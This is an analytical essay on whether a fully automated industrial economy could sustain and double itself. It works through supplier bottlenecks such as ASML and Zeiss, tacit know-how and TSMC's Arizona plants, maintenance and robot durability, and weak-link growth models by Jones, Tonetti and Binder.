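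A fast-growing system would have trouble finding scrap. If its output doubled every year and its machines lasted ten years, the machines it scrapped would have been built when its output was about a thousandth as large, so they would supply only about 0.1 per cent of its steel. The system would have to make iron from ore by *direct reduction*, which usually uses natural gas to remove the oxygen. Tarr gives the efficient size of a direct-reduction unit as 400,000 tons a year, so the electric route stays small even without scrap. Tarr found it cheaper than the blast furnace where gas is cheap compared with coal.

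### Idle plants, shared plants and stockpiles

A system that needs only a little of a product can still build the plant and use a fraction of it, but the plant ages even when it is idle. The one-product economy described earlier has 46 cents left from each dollar of output after paying for materials and wear. Suppose it must also keep up a $30 billion chip plant that lasts ten years, at a cost of $3 billion a year.

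| Yearly output | Upkeep of the chip plant, as a share of output | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 billion | 0.3% | 57% |
| $100 billion | 3% | 54% |
| $20 billion | 15% | 39% |
| $10 billion | 30% | 20% |
| $6.5 billion | 46% | 0% |

Without the chip plant, this economy would grow by 57.5 per cent a year. It needs an output of more than $1 trillion to keep the plant busy, but it grows almost as fast at a tenth of that size. It can maintain itself with an output as low as about $6.5 billion. The calculation ignores the power and chemicals that an idle plant uses. The economy would also have to acquire the plant first, which would take six and a half years of saving at an output of $10 billion.

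An economy with many underused plants must pay for all of them, so its smallest viable output depends on their total upkeep. If it needed 300 other plants costing $1 billion each, also with ten-year lives, upkeep would rise to $33 billion a year, and the smallest viable output would be $33 billion divided by 0.46, or about $72 billion. With 3,000 such plants, it would be about $660 billion. The number of separate kinds of plant a system needs, which is disputed, therefore matters at least as much as the cost of the most expensive one.

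Sharing a plant among products reduces the number of plants needed. TSMC says its chips go into more than 12,000 products, and Tarr describes a strip mill in Cleveland that could roll steel anywhere from 14 to 82 inches wide. Canadian factories made a wider range of goods than American ones of the same size, with less specialised equipment and more time lost changing from one product to the next. Lecraw judges from case studies that this cost them a good deal, probably more than the small size of their plants did, but nobody had measured the cost across industries.

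Stockpiling is another way to use a large plant briefly. A plant that can make ten years' supply of a chemical in one year could then shut down, and its machines could be used elsewhere. This suits a system that stays the same size. A system that doubles every year would need a ten-year stock equal to 1,023 times its first year's use.

Storage is also expensive for a fast-growing system, because stored goods cannot help it grow. At a growth rate of 57.5 per cent, compounded continuously, a dollar of machinery becomes about $18 of machinery in five years. A part made five years early therefore costs the system about 18 times as much as one made when needed. Stockpiles make sense for small quantities of items such as rare catalysts, because even at 18 times the cost they are a trivial part of the system's total cost.

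### Which part of the minimum comes from wages

Wages favour large plants only where they need few more people than small ones. Suppose a furnace needs ten operators at $100,000 a year each, whatever its size. Their wages add $10 a ton at an output of 100,000 tons a year but $1 a ton at a million tons, so the larger furnace has an advantage of $9 a ton. If robots and computing cost 8 per cent of present wages, as Binder estimates, the advantage falls to 72 cents. More generally, according to Lecraw, the efficient plant size falls as labour gets cheaper relative to equipment, because owners replace specialised machines with labour. The effect is small in industries where labour cannot do the machines' work.

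Low-volume machining would gain the most from full automation. Vernon argues in *Manufacturing and the US Economy* that small orders are expensive because people have to prepare the quotation, program the machine and send the bill. This office work can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars per order, while the steel in a low-volume steel part may be only a few per cent of its price. Shops that make parts in small numbers also use their machines only 10 to 20 per cent of the time, because set-up is slow and planning is poor.

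Software already removes much of this cost. The US firm SendCutSend quotes a price as soon as a customer uploads a design, then programs its laser cutters and schedules the job automatically. A part may need only a few minutes of human work. Vernon thinks such systems can bring machine use close to 100 per cent, which would cut the machine cost of each part to between a tenth and a fifth of its current level. Stamping still needs dies, which pay for themselves only over hundreds of thousands of parts, but laser cutting and bending can replace it for smaller runs. Most of the usual reasons for making machine parts in large batches would then disappear, so a core could make only as many of each part as it needed.

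The cost of design should fall in the same way, at least the part spent on engineers' pay. Test production would still take time and materials, and each new chip design would still need its own set of masks, the patterned plates that a lithography machine projects onto the wafer. A mask shop is small by the industry's standards. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Announced TSIF Public Listing* includes a photomask project in Round Rock that costs $224 million and creates 50 jobs.

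Chip plants would shrink much less. TSMC expects its Texas plant to employ 2,099 people at an average of about $135,700 a year, or $285 million in total. If the equipment lasts ten years and the buildings last 30, they cost about $1.7 billion a year, six times as much as the staff. Construction would also employ an average of 9,841 workers over three years, and at an assumed $100,000 a year each, their wages would make up about a third of the cost of the buildings. Free labour would therefore make the plant cheaper to build, but it would make the rest of the economy cheaper too. The plant would still need one machine for every step, and a small system would use only a fraction of those machines' capacity.

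## Suppliers and know-how that are hard to copy

A manufacturing system could include every plant that supplies a chip plant and still produce nothing usable, because parts from different plants have to fit together and some machines work only at settings that a few people know. The estimates so far don't account for this, since they treat the suppliers as a list of plants, each with a cost and a smallest workable size.

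### Tiers, sole sources and qualification

A manufacturer's direct suppliers form its first tier, their suppliers form the second, and so on back to the mines. For demanding products, the manufacturer *qualifies* each part before using it, which means it tests samples, inspects the supplier's process and then usually forbids the supplier to change that process without permission. Parts from another factory have to pass the same tests, even if that factory has the same machines.

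Manufacturers know their direct suppliers well, but many cannot name the firms two or three tiers back, so they can miss a weak point that their suppliers share. Suppose a carmaker buys brake controllers from two suppliers, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a long stoppage in any year. If the stoppages are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.25 per cent. But if the risk comes from a single chip plant that supplies them both, the chance is 5 per cent.

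The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on leading-edge chips. ASML's 2025 annual report lists more than 44,000 employees and 5,100 suppliers. About 900 of these suppliers provide the parts and modules that make up roughly 80 per cent of its products' bill of materials. The German firm Carl Zeiss SMT is its only supplier of lenses, mirrors and other critical optics, so Zeiss's capacity limits how many machines ASML can build. If Zeiss stopped deliveries for long, ASML would effectively have to stop doing business.

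ASML relies on single suppliers for many other parts too, especially in EUV machines. It sold only 327 lithography machines in 2025, so a second maker of a specialised part would get few orders. ASML describes its policy as "single sourcing, dual competence", which suggests that one firm makes a part while another keeps the ability to make it. Most of the key suppliers also have only a few factories.

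Many of the 900 suppliers probably do similar machining, so an automated system could combine their work and might not need 900 kinds of plant. Suppose each supplier had a plant worth $100 million that lasted ten years. Replacing the plants as they wore out would cost $9 billion a year. The one-product economy described earlier has 46 cents left from each dollar of output, so it would need an annual output of about $20 billion to pay for this. If flexible workshops could do the same work in 90 plants of that size, an output of about $2 billion would be enough. Neither figure includes the second tier of suppliers.

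### What the 2011 earthquake did to Japanese firms

In March 2011, an earthquake, a tsunami and a nuclear accident struck the north-east coast of Japan. The four worst-hit prefectures were severely damaged but produced only 4.6 per cent of Japan's output. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) used the disaster as a natural experiment to study how damage spreads through a supply network.

A credit-reporting agency gave the team the names of the suppliers and customers of about half of all Japanese firms, including nearly all those with more than five employees. The team matched the firms' addresses to maps of the damage. It then compared the sales growth of firms one, two or more links away from a firm in a damaged area with that of firms further away in the network.

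| Relation to a stricken firm | Drop in sales growth over the next year |
|---|---|
| Customer | 3.8 percentage points |
| Supplier | 3.1 percentage points |
| Customer's customer | 2.8 percentage points |
| Supplier's supplier | 2.1 percentage points |

The effect two links away was still about 70 per cent as large as the effect one link away. Using a model fitted to these data, the team estimated that the disaster cut Japan's economic growth by 0.47 percentage points. Growth had averaged 0.6 per cent a year over the previous decade. Without links between the stricken area and the rest of Japan, the loss would have been 0.21 points, less than half as much.

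Even so, a typical customer of a stricken firm lost a few percentage points of growth and stayed in business. Some found replacement suppliers. *Supply Chain Disruptions*, an early version of the study, found that firms with partners in the stricken area tended to form new links. Yearly figures also hide short stoppages, because a factory that closes for a month and then catches up shows almost no loss.

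Japan had 95 per cent of its economy left to provide substitutes and repairs, but a small system with one plant for each product would have no substitutes. Carvalho and colleagues cite a study of US disasters by Barrot and Sauvagnat, who found that damage to one supplier also hurt its customers' other suppliers, but only if the damaged firm made specialised parts that were hard to replace. For example, a carmaker that cannot get brake controllers also stops buying tyres. An optics plant like Zeiss's is an extreme case of such a supplier, so the Japanese averages probably understate the effect of losing it.

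### A shortage without a disaster

The memory-chip shortage that began in 2025 arose because memory makers had added little capacity after a severe slump in 2023, and then demand for AI servers rose faster than they could expand. It did not involve the loss of a key plant or of the knowledge needed to make the chips. According to ASML, memory prices had reached their highest level in at least a decade by the end of 2025.

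Ordering new machines cannot end such a shortage quickly. ASML can raise its output only gradually because it depends on Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. ASML expected sales of €36 billion to €40 billion in 2026, 10 to 22 per cent more than in 2025 and far short of a yearly doubling.

Some of this slowness comes from caution. ASML warns investors that if it expands and demand then falls, it will be left with idle factories, and its suppliers run the same risk. A single owner of the whole chain would plan its own demand for chips, so it could order optics factories years ahead without fear of losing the customer. It would still have to build those factories before the lithography machines that use their optics.

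### If the chip industry's staff vanished

*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that experienced workers hold and have never fully written down. In his conversation with Cotra, Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as the settings one machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Lee suspects that AI systems would lack the same knowledge, in chip-making and throughout the economy.

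Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on this work, because automating it is profitable. Cotra's second reply is that AI may become so good at learning that it doesn't need such training. It would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by experiment.

Cotra first replies that gradual automation would let AI learn beside the experts for years, whereas in Lee's scenario they vanish before anyone has recorded what they know. Lee allows that some AI might by then hold the information the others need. The dispute is then about how much of the supply chain this training would cover. Their interviewer, Clara Collier, points out that many suppliers further upstream offer much less profit to anyone who automates them. An AI developer has good reason to collect data from TSMC's plants, but less reason to collect it from a firm that makes one valve for those plants.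 Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle such work, much as language models learned many mental tasks at once from a broad range of text.

For the neglected suppliers, the argument depends on the second reply, where the pace of experiments matters. Turning a blank wafer into finished chips can take up to six months, according to ASML. At six months per run, a plant that had to correct ten faults one after another would need five years if each fault showed up only in the finished chip, however quickly the AI reasoned. Testing hundreds of settings in parallel and measuring wafers partway through could make this much faster. Both Lee's estimate of "decades" and the assumption that fast learners would need only months are guesses.

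### TSMC's plants in Arizona

Nobody can run Lee's experiment, but TSMC has tried something related by moving advanced chip-making from Taiwan to the Arizona desert. It announced a $12 billion investment in 2020, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase*. By December 2026 the plan had grown to $265 billion.

TSMC's first Arizona plant was supposed to reach full production in 2024. Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan* (2024) reports that the company could not find enough skilled workers to install its equipment, and that disputes arose over safety and management. TSMC moved the date to 2025 and reached an agreement with the construction unions. It also postponed the second plant from 2026 to 2027 or 2028. According to tradingcenter.it's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona*, the first plant entered volume production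 in the last quarter of 2024, so the delay was shorter than the company had feared.

Once the machines were in place, the manufacturing process transferred well, even though the local team had not developed it. Arizona's early yields (the share of chips that work) were above those of comparable plants in Taiwan in 2024, Fortune reported. In May 2026, Borecraft's *TSMC’s Arizona fab is finally profitable after $1.25B in losses* put the yield of the 4-nanometre line at about 92 per cent, a few points above similar production in Hsinchu. TSMC tries to make such transfers routine by running several plants with identical recipes, tools and methods for tracking defects, according to Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one*.

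Apple expects more than 100 million chips from TSMC's Arizona site in 2026 (AppleInsider, *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year*, 2026), and AMD has shipped millions of server processors made there. These counts do not show how many wafers the plant processes, because chips differ in size. The second plant should begin volume production in the third quarter of 2027 (The Korea Times, *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push*, 2026). Equipment installation in the third plant is due to begin in September 2027 (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026).

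TSMC still makes nearly all of its 2-nanometre chips, its newest technology, in Taiwan, according to a CNBC report relayed by UA.News. Manufacturing abroad also costs more. In *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the company expected the growth of its overseas plants to lower its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points, and later by 3 to 4. Since those plants make only part of its output, the difference in margin between an overseas plant and a Taiwanese one must be larger than that.

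Lee suggested that the difficulty of moving unwritten knowledge to America might be the main obstacle to building chip plants there. TSMC's experience in Arizona gives some support to this, though the scarce know-how was largely that of installers. The yields there count against the stronger claim that a process cannot be moved away from the people who developed it. But TSMC copied a working process while its experts in Taiwan were still alive and working for the company, and Lee's experiment removes those people. TSMC also guards their knowledge closely. When it discussed using part of Terafab, a chip complex planned by Elon Musk, its chief executive insisted that TSMC would have to run any shared plant, according to Zhang's account of the October 2026 earnings call.

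For Cotra, the Arizona plants are better evidence for learning from a running factory than for learning from textbooks. A company could train AI on material such as identical recipes and defect records. Introducing a new process takes much longer than copying an existing one. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July 2026 that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching high volume takes five to seven years, and that there are "no shortcuts".

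### One weak step

The failure of a rubber seal called an O-ring destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, although most of the shuttle's other parts worked. The economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the seal in 1993. If a product needs *n* steps, and each succeeds with probability *q*, the share of good products is *q*ⁿ. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025) reports that making an advanced chip takes more than 1,000 steps.

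| Success rate of each step | Good products after 100 steps | Good products after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.995% | 99.5% | 95% |

By this formula, a yield of 92 per cent after 1,000 steps means each step fails about once in 12,000 attempts. Real yields also depend on the size of the chip, and inspectors catch some errors in time to repair them. Still, an AI system that performed 999 steps perfectly but spoiled half the wafers in the last step would have a yield of 50 per cent.

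If each of 900 suppliers has a 1 per cent chance of a serious stoppage in a given year, about nine will have one in an average year. Stocks of parts can cover a short stoppage, but a long one at the only supplier of a part stops production.

The engineer who proposed the separable industrial core described earlier accepts the O-ring theory and uses it to argue that full automation is feasible. In his experience, much of what goes wrong in factories is avoidable. For example, the person who built a machine leaves and nobody else understands it, or a weak engineer keeps changing a reliable process without being able to tell whether the changes help, until it fails. He expects that most of these failures would disappear if AI gave every firm the skill of a good engineer. Better design can also remove tasks that robots do badly, for example by replacing flexible wires with rigid conductors.

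If a product passes through ten firms and 80 per cent of each firm's work is good, only 11 per cent of the final products are good. If one firm improves to 98 per cent, that share rises to 13 per cent, but if all ten do, it rises to 82 per cent. This could explain why a single excellent factory gains so little from its own efforts today, and why AI that improved every firm at once might achieve far more than past attempts at automation suggest.

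His evidence is one engineer's experience, and some failures would happen even under good management. It takes many trials to tell whether a change has improved a step that already works well. A step that fails once in 10,000 runs will fail about ten times in 100,000 runs, and one twice as reliable will fail about five times. Chance alone often produces a gap that large, so an engineer needs several hundred thousand runs to be fairly confident. At one part a minute, 300,000 runs take seven months. Engineers can shorten this by measuring a quantity such as the thickness of a film instead of counting failures, or by pooling results from many identical machines, though a small system has fewer of those.

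### What automation could ease and what would remain

Much of the work in a supply network is handling information, and AI could make that far cheaper. It could search for a factory that can make an unusual part, compare drawings and draft the contract. If one system controlled several tiers, it would have data on its suppliers' suppliers, and the carmaker in the earlier example would know that both its controllers depended on the same chip plant. AI could also record every change to a machine and the reason for it, so that no process depended on the memory of someone who might leave.

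Training would also become much easier, because robots could copy skills from one another. ASML writes that engineers with the right expertise are scarce and rarely found in other industries, and that its staff take longer to learn as its products become more complex. Just over half of its employees have worked there for less than five years. With robots, a shortage of installers like the one TSMC had in Arizona would last only until the first robots could do the work well.

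TrendForce reports that chipmakers can need up to a year after installing their tools to qualify a production line and raise its output, and longer for more advanced chips. If chip capacity doubled every year and each new line took a full year to qualify, half of all lines would not yet be in normal production. Wafers would still have to pass through the machines even if AI could analyse the test results in seconds.

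Single sites would also remain a risk until the system built duplicates, which cost money to maintain and often sit idle. In lithography, at least, the loss of a site would take effect slowly, because about 95 per cent of the machines ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. If the only optics plant burned down, existing chip plants could keep working for years, provided they had spare parts. The system could not expand its leading-edge chip-making, but it would have time to rebuild the optics plant if it still had the know-how.

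Export controls are a legal barrier, so better engineering does not remove them. ASML needs licences to export its EUV machines and some older types, and US rules limit what it can do for advanced chip plants in China. China has in turn restricted exports of some minerals. If all people died, nobody would enforce these rules, but they would already have affected where plants were built. An automated economy confined to one country would start with whatever its government had bought or built. If that did not include EUV machines, it would have to reproduce the work of ASML, Zeiss and several hundred other firms, or use older chips.

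## Maintenance and the last tasks that need people

A system that had every plant and all the know-how it needed would still run down if nothing could repair it. In routine production, a lathe makes the same cut thousands of times, and engineers can lay out the parts and tools to suit a robot. But repairs differ from one job to the next. A motor that stops may have a worn bearing, a loose connector or a faulty controller, and the repairer has to find out which before starting work. The broken part often sits behind other parts, in a space meant for a human arm and a spanner. Bolts rust, and old repairs leave machines that no longer match their drawings. Repair robots have motors and cables too, so they will also break down.

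In his conversation with Cotra, Lee guesses that chip plants have already automated most of their routine work. He says they still need people on the night shift because machines sometimes have to be fixed.

### How much work maintenance takes

Maintenance and repair make up 18 per cent of the manual work in Binder's self-reproducing economy, or roughly 6 per cent of all its tasks. The figure comes from US data on occupations, so it probably misses the small fixes that machine operators do themselves.

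US government statistics also show how fast firms' plant loses value, which is a rough guide to how much they must replace. The rates vary widely between industries, according to Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*. Plant loses around 3 per cent of its value a year at power and water companies, which own mostly long-lived structures, and more than 15 per cent at electronics manufacturers, which own mostly short-lived equipment. For factory equipment in general, including robot arms, the official rates of 10 to 20 per cent imply an average life of five to ten years. But people maintain these machines, and most would wear out sooner without repairs.

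### Robot bodies and hands

Humanoid robots may wear out much sooner. Lee contrasts a human body, which can work for 10 to 30 years, with a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. He says nobody could make money from a robot that had to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow had worn out.

His real example is Starship, whose wheeled robots deliver lunches along pavements at four miles an hour. When Lee saw them six years earlier, they worked well and he expected them to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects the reasons include the cost of making them reliable, the human labour of maintaining them and thin profit margins, though he admits he cannot say exactly why.

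At Binder's prices, a $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks, so it loses money if its owner scraps it after one. If it lasts a year, it earns almost nine times its price. How easy a robot is to repair on site matters more than how often it fails. If a new elbow motor costs $500 and takes half a day to fit, replacing one every week would cost about $45,000 a year in parts and lost time, or 17 per cent of the $263,000 that the robot's work is worth. Sending the robot to the factory for a week after each week of work would cost half of that value.

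The hand is the hardest part of the human body for robots to match. It has many touch sensors, moves very precisely and heals when cut. According to Clara Collier's summary, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that robots lack even the sensors to record the signals that guide human fingers. Others reply that different sensors could work instead, as self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for the limits of cameras.

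Binder thinks much simpler hands would be enough. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have built underwater structures with remote-controlled submersibles. These cases are good evidence that a crude hand can do skilled work under skilled control, which supports Cotra's view that robots are held back more by their brains than by their bodies. They provide little evidence about durability, because people maintain the manipulators.

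### A line of 100 stations

Suppose a production line has 100 stations, each in working order 99.9 per cent of the time. With no buffers (stocks of parts between stations), the whole line stops whenever one station does. If faults occur independently, the line runs about 90 per cent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰).

How much of the time a line runs depends heavily on how quickly a technician can reach it. A station that fails once in 1,000 working hours and takes an hour to repair works 99.9 per cent of the time. If the nearest technician is far away and each repair takes ten hours, the station still works 99 per cent of the time, but a line of 100 such stations runs only 37 per cent of the time, or 50 per cent if stations cannot fail while the line is stopped. Buffers of parts between stations help with short stoppages. At one part a minute, each gap between stations needs 60 parts to cover a one-hour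 stoppage, but 600 to cover a ten-hour one, or nearly 60,000 along the whole line.

### Robots that replace themselves

If robots last two years, their makers must replace half the stock each year before it can grow. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, Binder's model reaches more than 20 million robots about four years after full automation. With a two-year life, 20 million robots would need ten million replacements a year. The same post cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged, so replacements alone could take most of that output.

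Repairs also take up robots' time. Suppose each robot builds *p* robots a year when it is not repairing anything, spends a share *q* of its time on repairs and lasts *L* years on average. The stock then grows each year at a rate of

(1 − *q*)*p* − 1/*L*

The number *p* has to cover all the labour behind a robot, including mining and steelmaking.

| Robots built per robot per year (*p*) | Time spent on repairs (*q*) | Life in years (*L*) | Growth rate | Doubling time |
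|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 0.8 | 10 months |
| 1 | 20% | 5 | 0.6 | 14 months |
| 1 | 20% | 2 | 0.3 | 28 months |
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 0 | never |
| 1 | 20% | 1 | −0.2 | the stock shrinks |
| 2 | 20% | 2 | 1.1 | 8 months |

The stock grows only if each robot builds more than one successor during its life. The formula assumes that robots wear out at random, whatever their age. If every robot lasted exactly two years, a growing stock would lose fewer of them, because most would be new. The doubling time in the third row would then be about 16 months instead of 28.

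Binder's prices suggest that *p* could be much higher than in the table. If a robot's whole $30,000 price went on wages at $30 an hour, building one would take 1,000 hours of human labour. A robot working around the clock at a person's speed could then build almost nine a year. A two-year life would hardly matter, and the supply of factories and materials would limit growth instead. But if robots cost $300,000 and worked at half a person's speed, each could build only 0.44 a year. With a two-year life and a fifth of their time spent on repairs, their number would shrink. Durability therefore matters most in the early years, while robots are slow and expensive.

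A system without people would also have some faults that its robots could not repair. These shorten a machine's life in the same way as wear. A machine that has ten faults a year lasts about ten years if robots can repair 99 per cent of them, but only about one year if they can repair 90 per cent. The system can therefore leave some faults unrepaired if it can build new machines fast enough. This is practical for motors and robots, which it makes in large numbers, but much less practical for a dam or the only plant that makes lithography optics.

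### Why large fleets are easier to maintain

A small system needs proportionally more spare parts than a large one. Suppose each robot's elbow motor fails once a year on average, and a replacement takes a tenth of a year to arrive. The table shows how many spares the owner needs to keep the chance of running out during that wait to 1 per cent or less.

| Robots | Failures expected during the wait | Spare motors needed | Spares per 100 robots |
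|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 40 |
| 100 | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 124 | 12 |

Random failures partly average out in a large fleet, so its owner needs a smaller margin. This doesn't hold if all the robots have the same defect, since one bad batch of bearings could stop thousands of them in the same month.

Pooling technicians also shortens the wait for repairs. If 20 neighbouring workshops each had one fault a week, and repairs took four hours on average, a single robot technician could serve them all and be busy less than half the time. If faults came at random and repair times varied widely, a broken machine would wait an average of about 3.6 hours for the technician to become free. With 40 workshops and two technicians, each technician would have the same amount of work, but the average wait would fall to 1.2 hours. This calculation ignores travel time,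 which would use up much of the gain if the workshops were far apart.

Rare faults also show up sooner in large fleets. A fault that occurs once in a million hours of operation would appear about once in 11 years among ten robots working around the clock, but more than twice a day among 100,000. Once one robot has learned the repair, the others can copy it.

Lee considers robot durability a serious obstacle because he thinks an AI population would need tens of millions of bodies. If it needed only a thousand, he says, it could manage with robots that broke down every week, by constantly repairing or replacing them.

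### How far output can grow while people do the rest

Until robots can do every task, people will have to do the remaining ones. Suppose production needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, the number of workers stays the same, and machines take over a share *x* of the work. If all the freed workers move to the remaining tasks, those tasks get 1/(1 − *x*) times as much labour, and output can rise by at most the same factor. A factory with 100 workers that automates 95 of their jobs could put all 100 on the work that five used to do, and make up to 20 times as much. If the 95 left instead, output could not rise.

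Binder uses this arithmetic to argue that a few tasks that resist automation would not prevent an industrial explosion. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. That would take about four years and four months at one doubling a year, and he expects AI to have learned the last tasks by then. The argument requires office workers to become competent at jobs such as repairing pumps, perhaps with an AI instructing them. It also concerns only the tasks that industry depends on, because industry can expand without everything else expanding equally, as defenders of a small industrial core point out.

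Lee's objection, that the last 1 per cent of the work keeps someone at every site, applies mainly to small sites. At a mine with 400 workers, automating 99 per cent of the work leaves four jobs, enough to keep one person there at all hours. Output per worker then rises a hundredfold, as the formula predicts. A pumping station with only four workers, one on each shift, would still need all four after automation. Where a travelling crew would be too slow, an operator elsewhere could control a robot on site. Someone would have to travel only for jobs that the robot physically could not do.

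The last 1 per cent may also take a long time to automate. Lee says Waymo's self-driving cars handled 99 per cent of cases correctly ten years ago, and predicting when they would reach 99.99 per cent proved very hard. Automating the whole of a task also often brings little profit. A simple machine that does 90 per cent of a task, with a person to bring it boxes of parts, can be cheaper than a humanoid that does everything. Lee therefore expects people and robots to keep working side by side for a long time.

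If tasks must be done in fixed proportions, an economy that still needed people for one task in 20 could grow twentyfold with their help, but it would stop completely if they disappeared, unless it found another way to do those tasks.

### Weak links

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes such bottlenecks, which economists call weak links. Coey uses as an example a model by Jones and Tonetti, who measure how flexible production is by the *elasticity of substitution* between tasks. An elasticity of zero means that tasks must be combined in fixed proportions. At 0.3, the value in their March 2026 draft, a 10 per cent rise in the relative cost of one task reduces its relative use by about 3 per cent. At any value below one, output stays finite even if machines can do unlimited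 amounts of every task but one.

The table applies their formulas to an economy where all tasks matter equally. People do every task at first, and machines then take over 95 per cent of them and can do unlimited amounts of each.

| | Fixed recipe | Elasticity of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the remaining tasks stays the same | no gain | 3.6 times |
| All freed workers move to the remaining tasks | 20 times | 72 times |

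Binder's twentyfold growth is in the lower left. Jones and Tonetti's formula for automating 95 per cent of tasks gives the 3.6 in the upper right. Whether freed workers can move to the remaining tasks therefore matters more here than the elasticity.

The same is true of office work. Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited automation of all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth. The same formula would give a gain of about 48 per cent if the freed workers moved into the other human jobs and doubled the labour there, even with no extra machinery.

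The elasticity has some empirical support. Computer chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s to 3.0 per cent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen.

### Freezing automation in 1950

To find out how much automation contributed to past growth, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each of several sectors and to estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By this measure, machines did 33 per cent of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Combining this with official data on output, capital and wages, they estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

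They then imagine that machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no more tasks. This would have eliminated at least 87 per cent of the growth in productivity between 1950 and 2023. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the tasks, but the other two-thirds, still done by people, would have limited output. In car-making, stopping machines from taking over more tasks after 1987 would have eliminated at least 57 per cent of productivity growth over the next 30 years.

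The 87 per cent figure is sensitive to the assumptions. With an elasticity of 0.1, the minimum loss is 57 per cent. If the pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the gap between how much machines and people improved nearly disappears, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the loss in that case. The direction of the result is believable, but its size depends on ChatGPT's estimate of the historical pace of automation.

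### Two projections

Jones and Tonetti use the same model to project future growth. If automation continues as it has in the past, incomes will be only 13 per cent above their present trend in 2060. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth will approach 10 per cent a year by 2040, and incomes will become infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

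These numbers have changed between drafts. The 19 per cent gain by 2060 given earlier comes from Jones and Tonetti's January draft, which used an elasticity of 0.5. In a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) showed growth in the fast case rising to 13 per cent. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts faster growth, of at least 30 per cent by 2040. It argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. It predicts that robots will match people at general physical work by about 2030, leaving things like energy as most of the remaining limits on growth. Part of its evidence about robots is AI's rapid improvement at long computer tasks, which does not measure how long a robot's joints will last.

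### How the two models differ

The economy in Binder's model uses inputs in fixed proportions, so it is even less flexible than Jones and Tonetti's, but it doubles every year. Weak links therefore make growth slow only when the economy cannot make more of one of them, which in Jones and Tonetti's model is people.

| | Jones and Tonetti | Binder |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | gradual, as machines improve | complete from the start |
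| Output measured | income from the whole economy | physical output, mainly of heavy industry |
| Source of growth | new ideas and better machines | more machines of the same kind |
| Share of output invested | 20% | 100% in the basic calculation |
| Substitution between inputs | limited | none |

The growth of a fully automated economy depends heavily on the share of output it invests. Jones and Tonetti's model economy starts with capital worth 2.5 times its yearly output, and 5 per cent of that capital wears out each year. If the economy suddenly needed no labour and its machines stayed equally productive, investing 20 per cent of output would make it grow by 3 per cent a year, and investing all of it would make it grow by 35 per cent.

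Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines do every task, so the two models disagree mainly about how soon machines will do so. Jones and Tonetti give five examples of work that people will probably still do for decades: caring for a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten class, playing professional sport, negotiating a delicate business deal, and rewiring a renovated building. Of these, a self-sufficient production system would need only the electrician's work, plus the negotiation if it traded with people.

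## How automated production is in 2026

By Cotra's test, no major sector is automated yet, because each would stop producing if people disappeared. The test shows no progress until machines can keep part of a sector running alone, so measures of partial automation are also useful, though they give very different pictures. Jones and Tonetti, relying on ChatGPT's estimates, put the share of tasks done by machines in US private business at 81 per cent in 2023. But industrial robots do only a small part of the world's factory work, and roughly 330 million people still work in manufacturing.

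### Five million robots

Factories used 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Most are arms fixed in one place. Factories installed more than 600,000 new robots that year, but the total rose by only about 400,000, so roughly three in ten of the new robots must have replaced old ones. At that rate of growth, the number in use would double about every eight years.

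The federation also publishes *robot density*, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. The table lists the installations alongside densities from the federation's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026).

| | Robots installed in 2025 | Robots per 10,000 workers | Workers per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 30,000 | 1,066 | 9 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | 469 | 21 |
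| Japan | 36,200 | 452 | 22 |
| United States | 38,500 | 323 | 31 |
| China | 354,000 | 193 | 52 |
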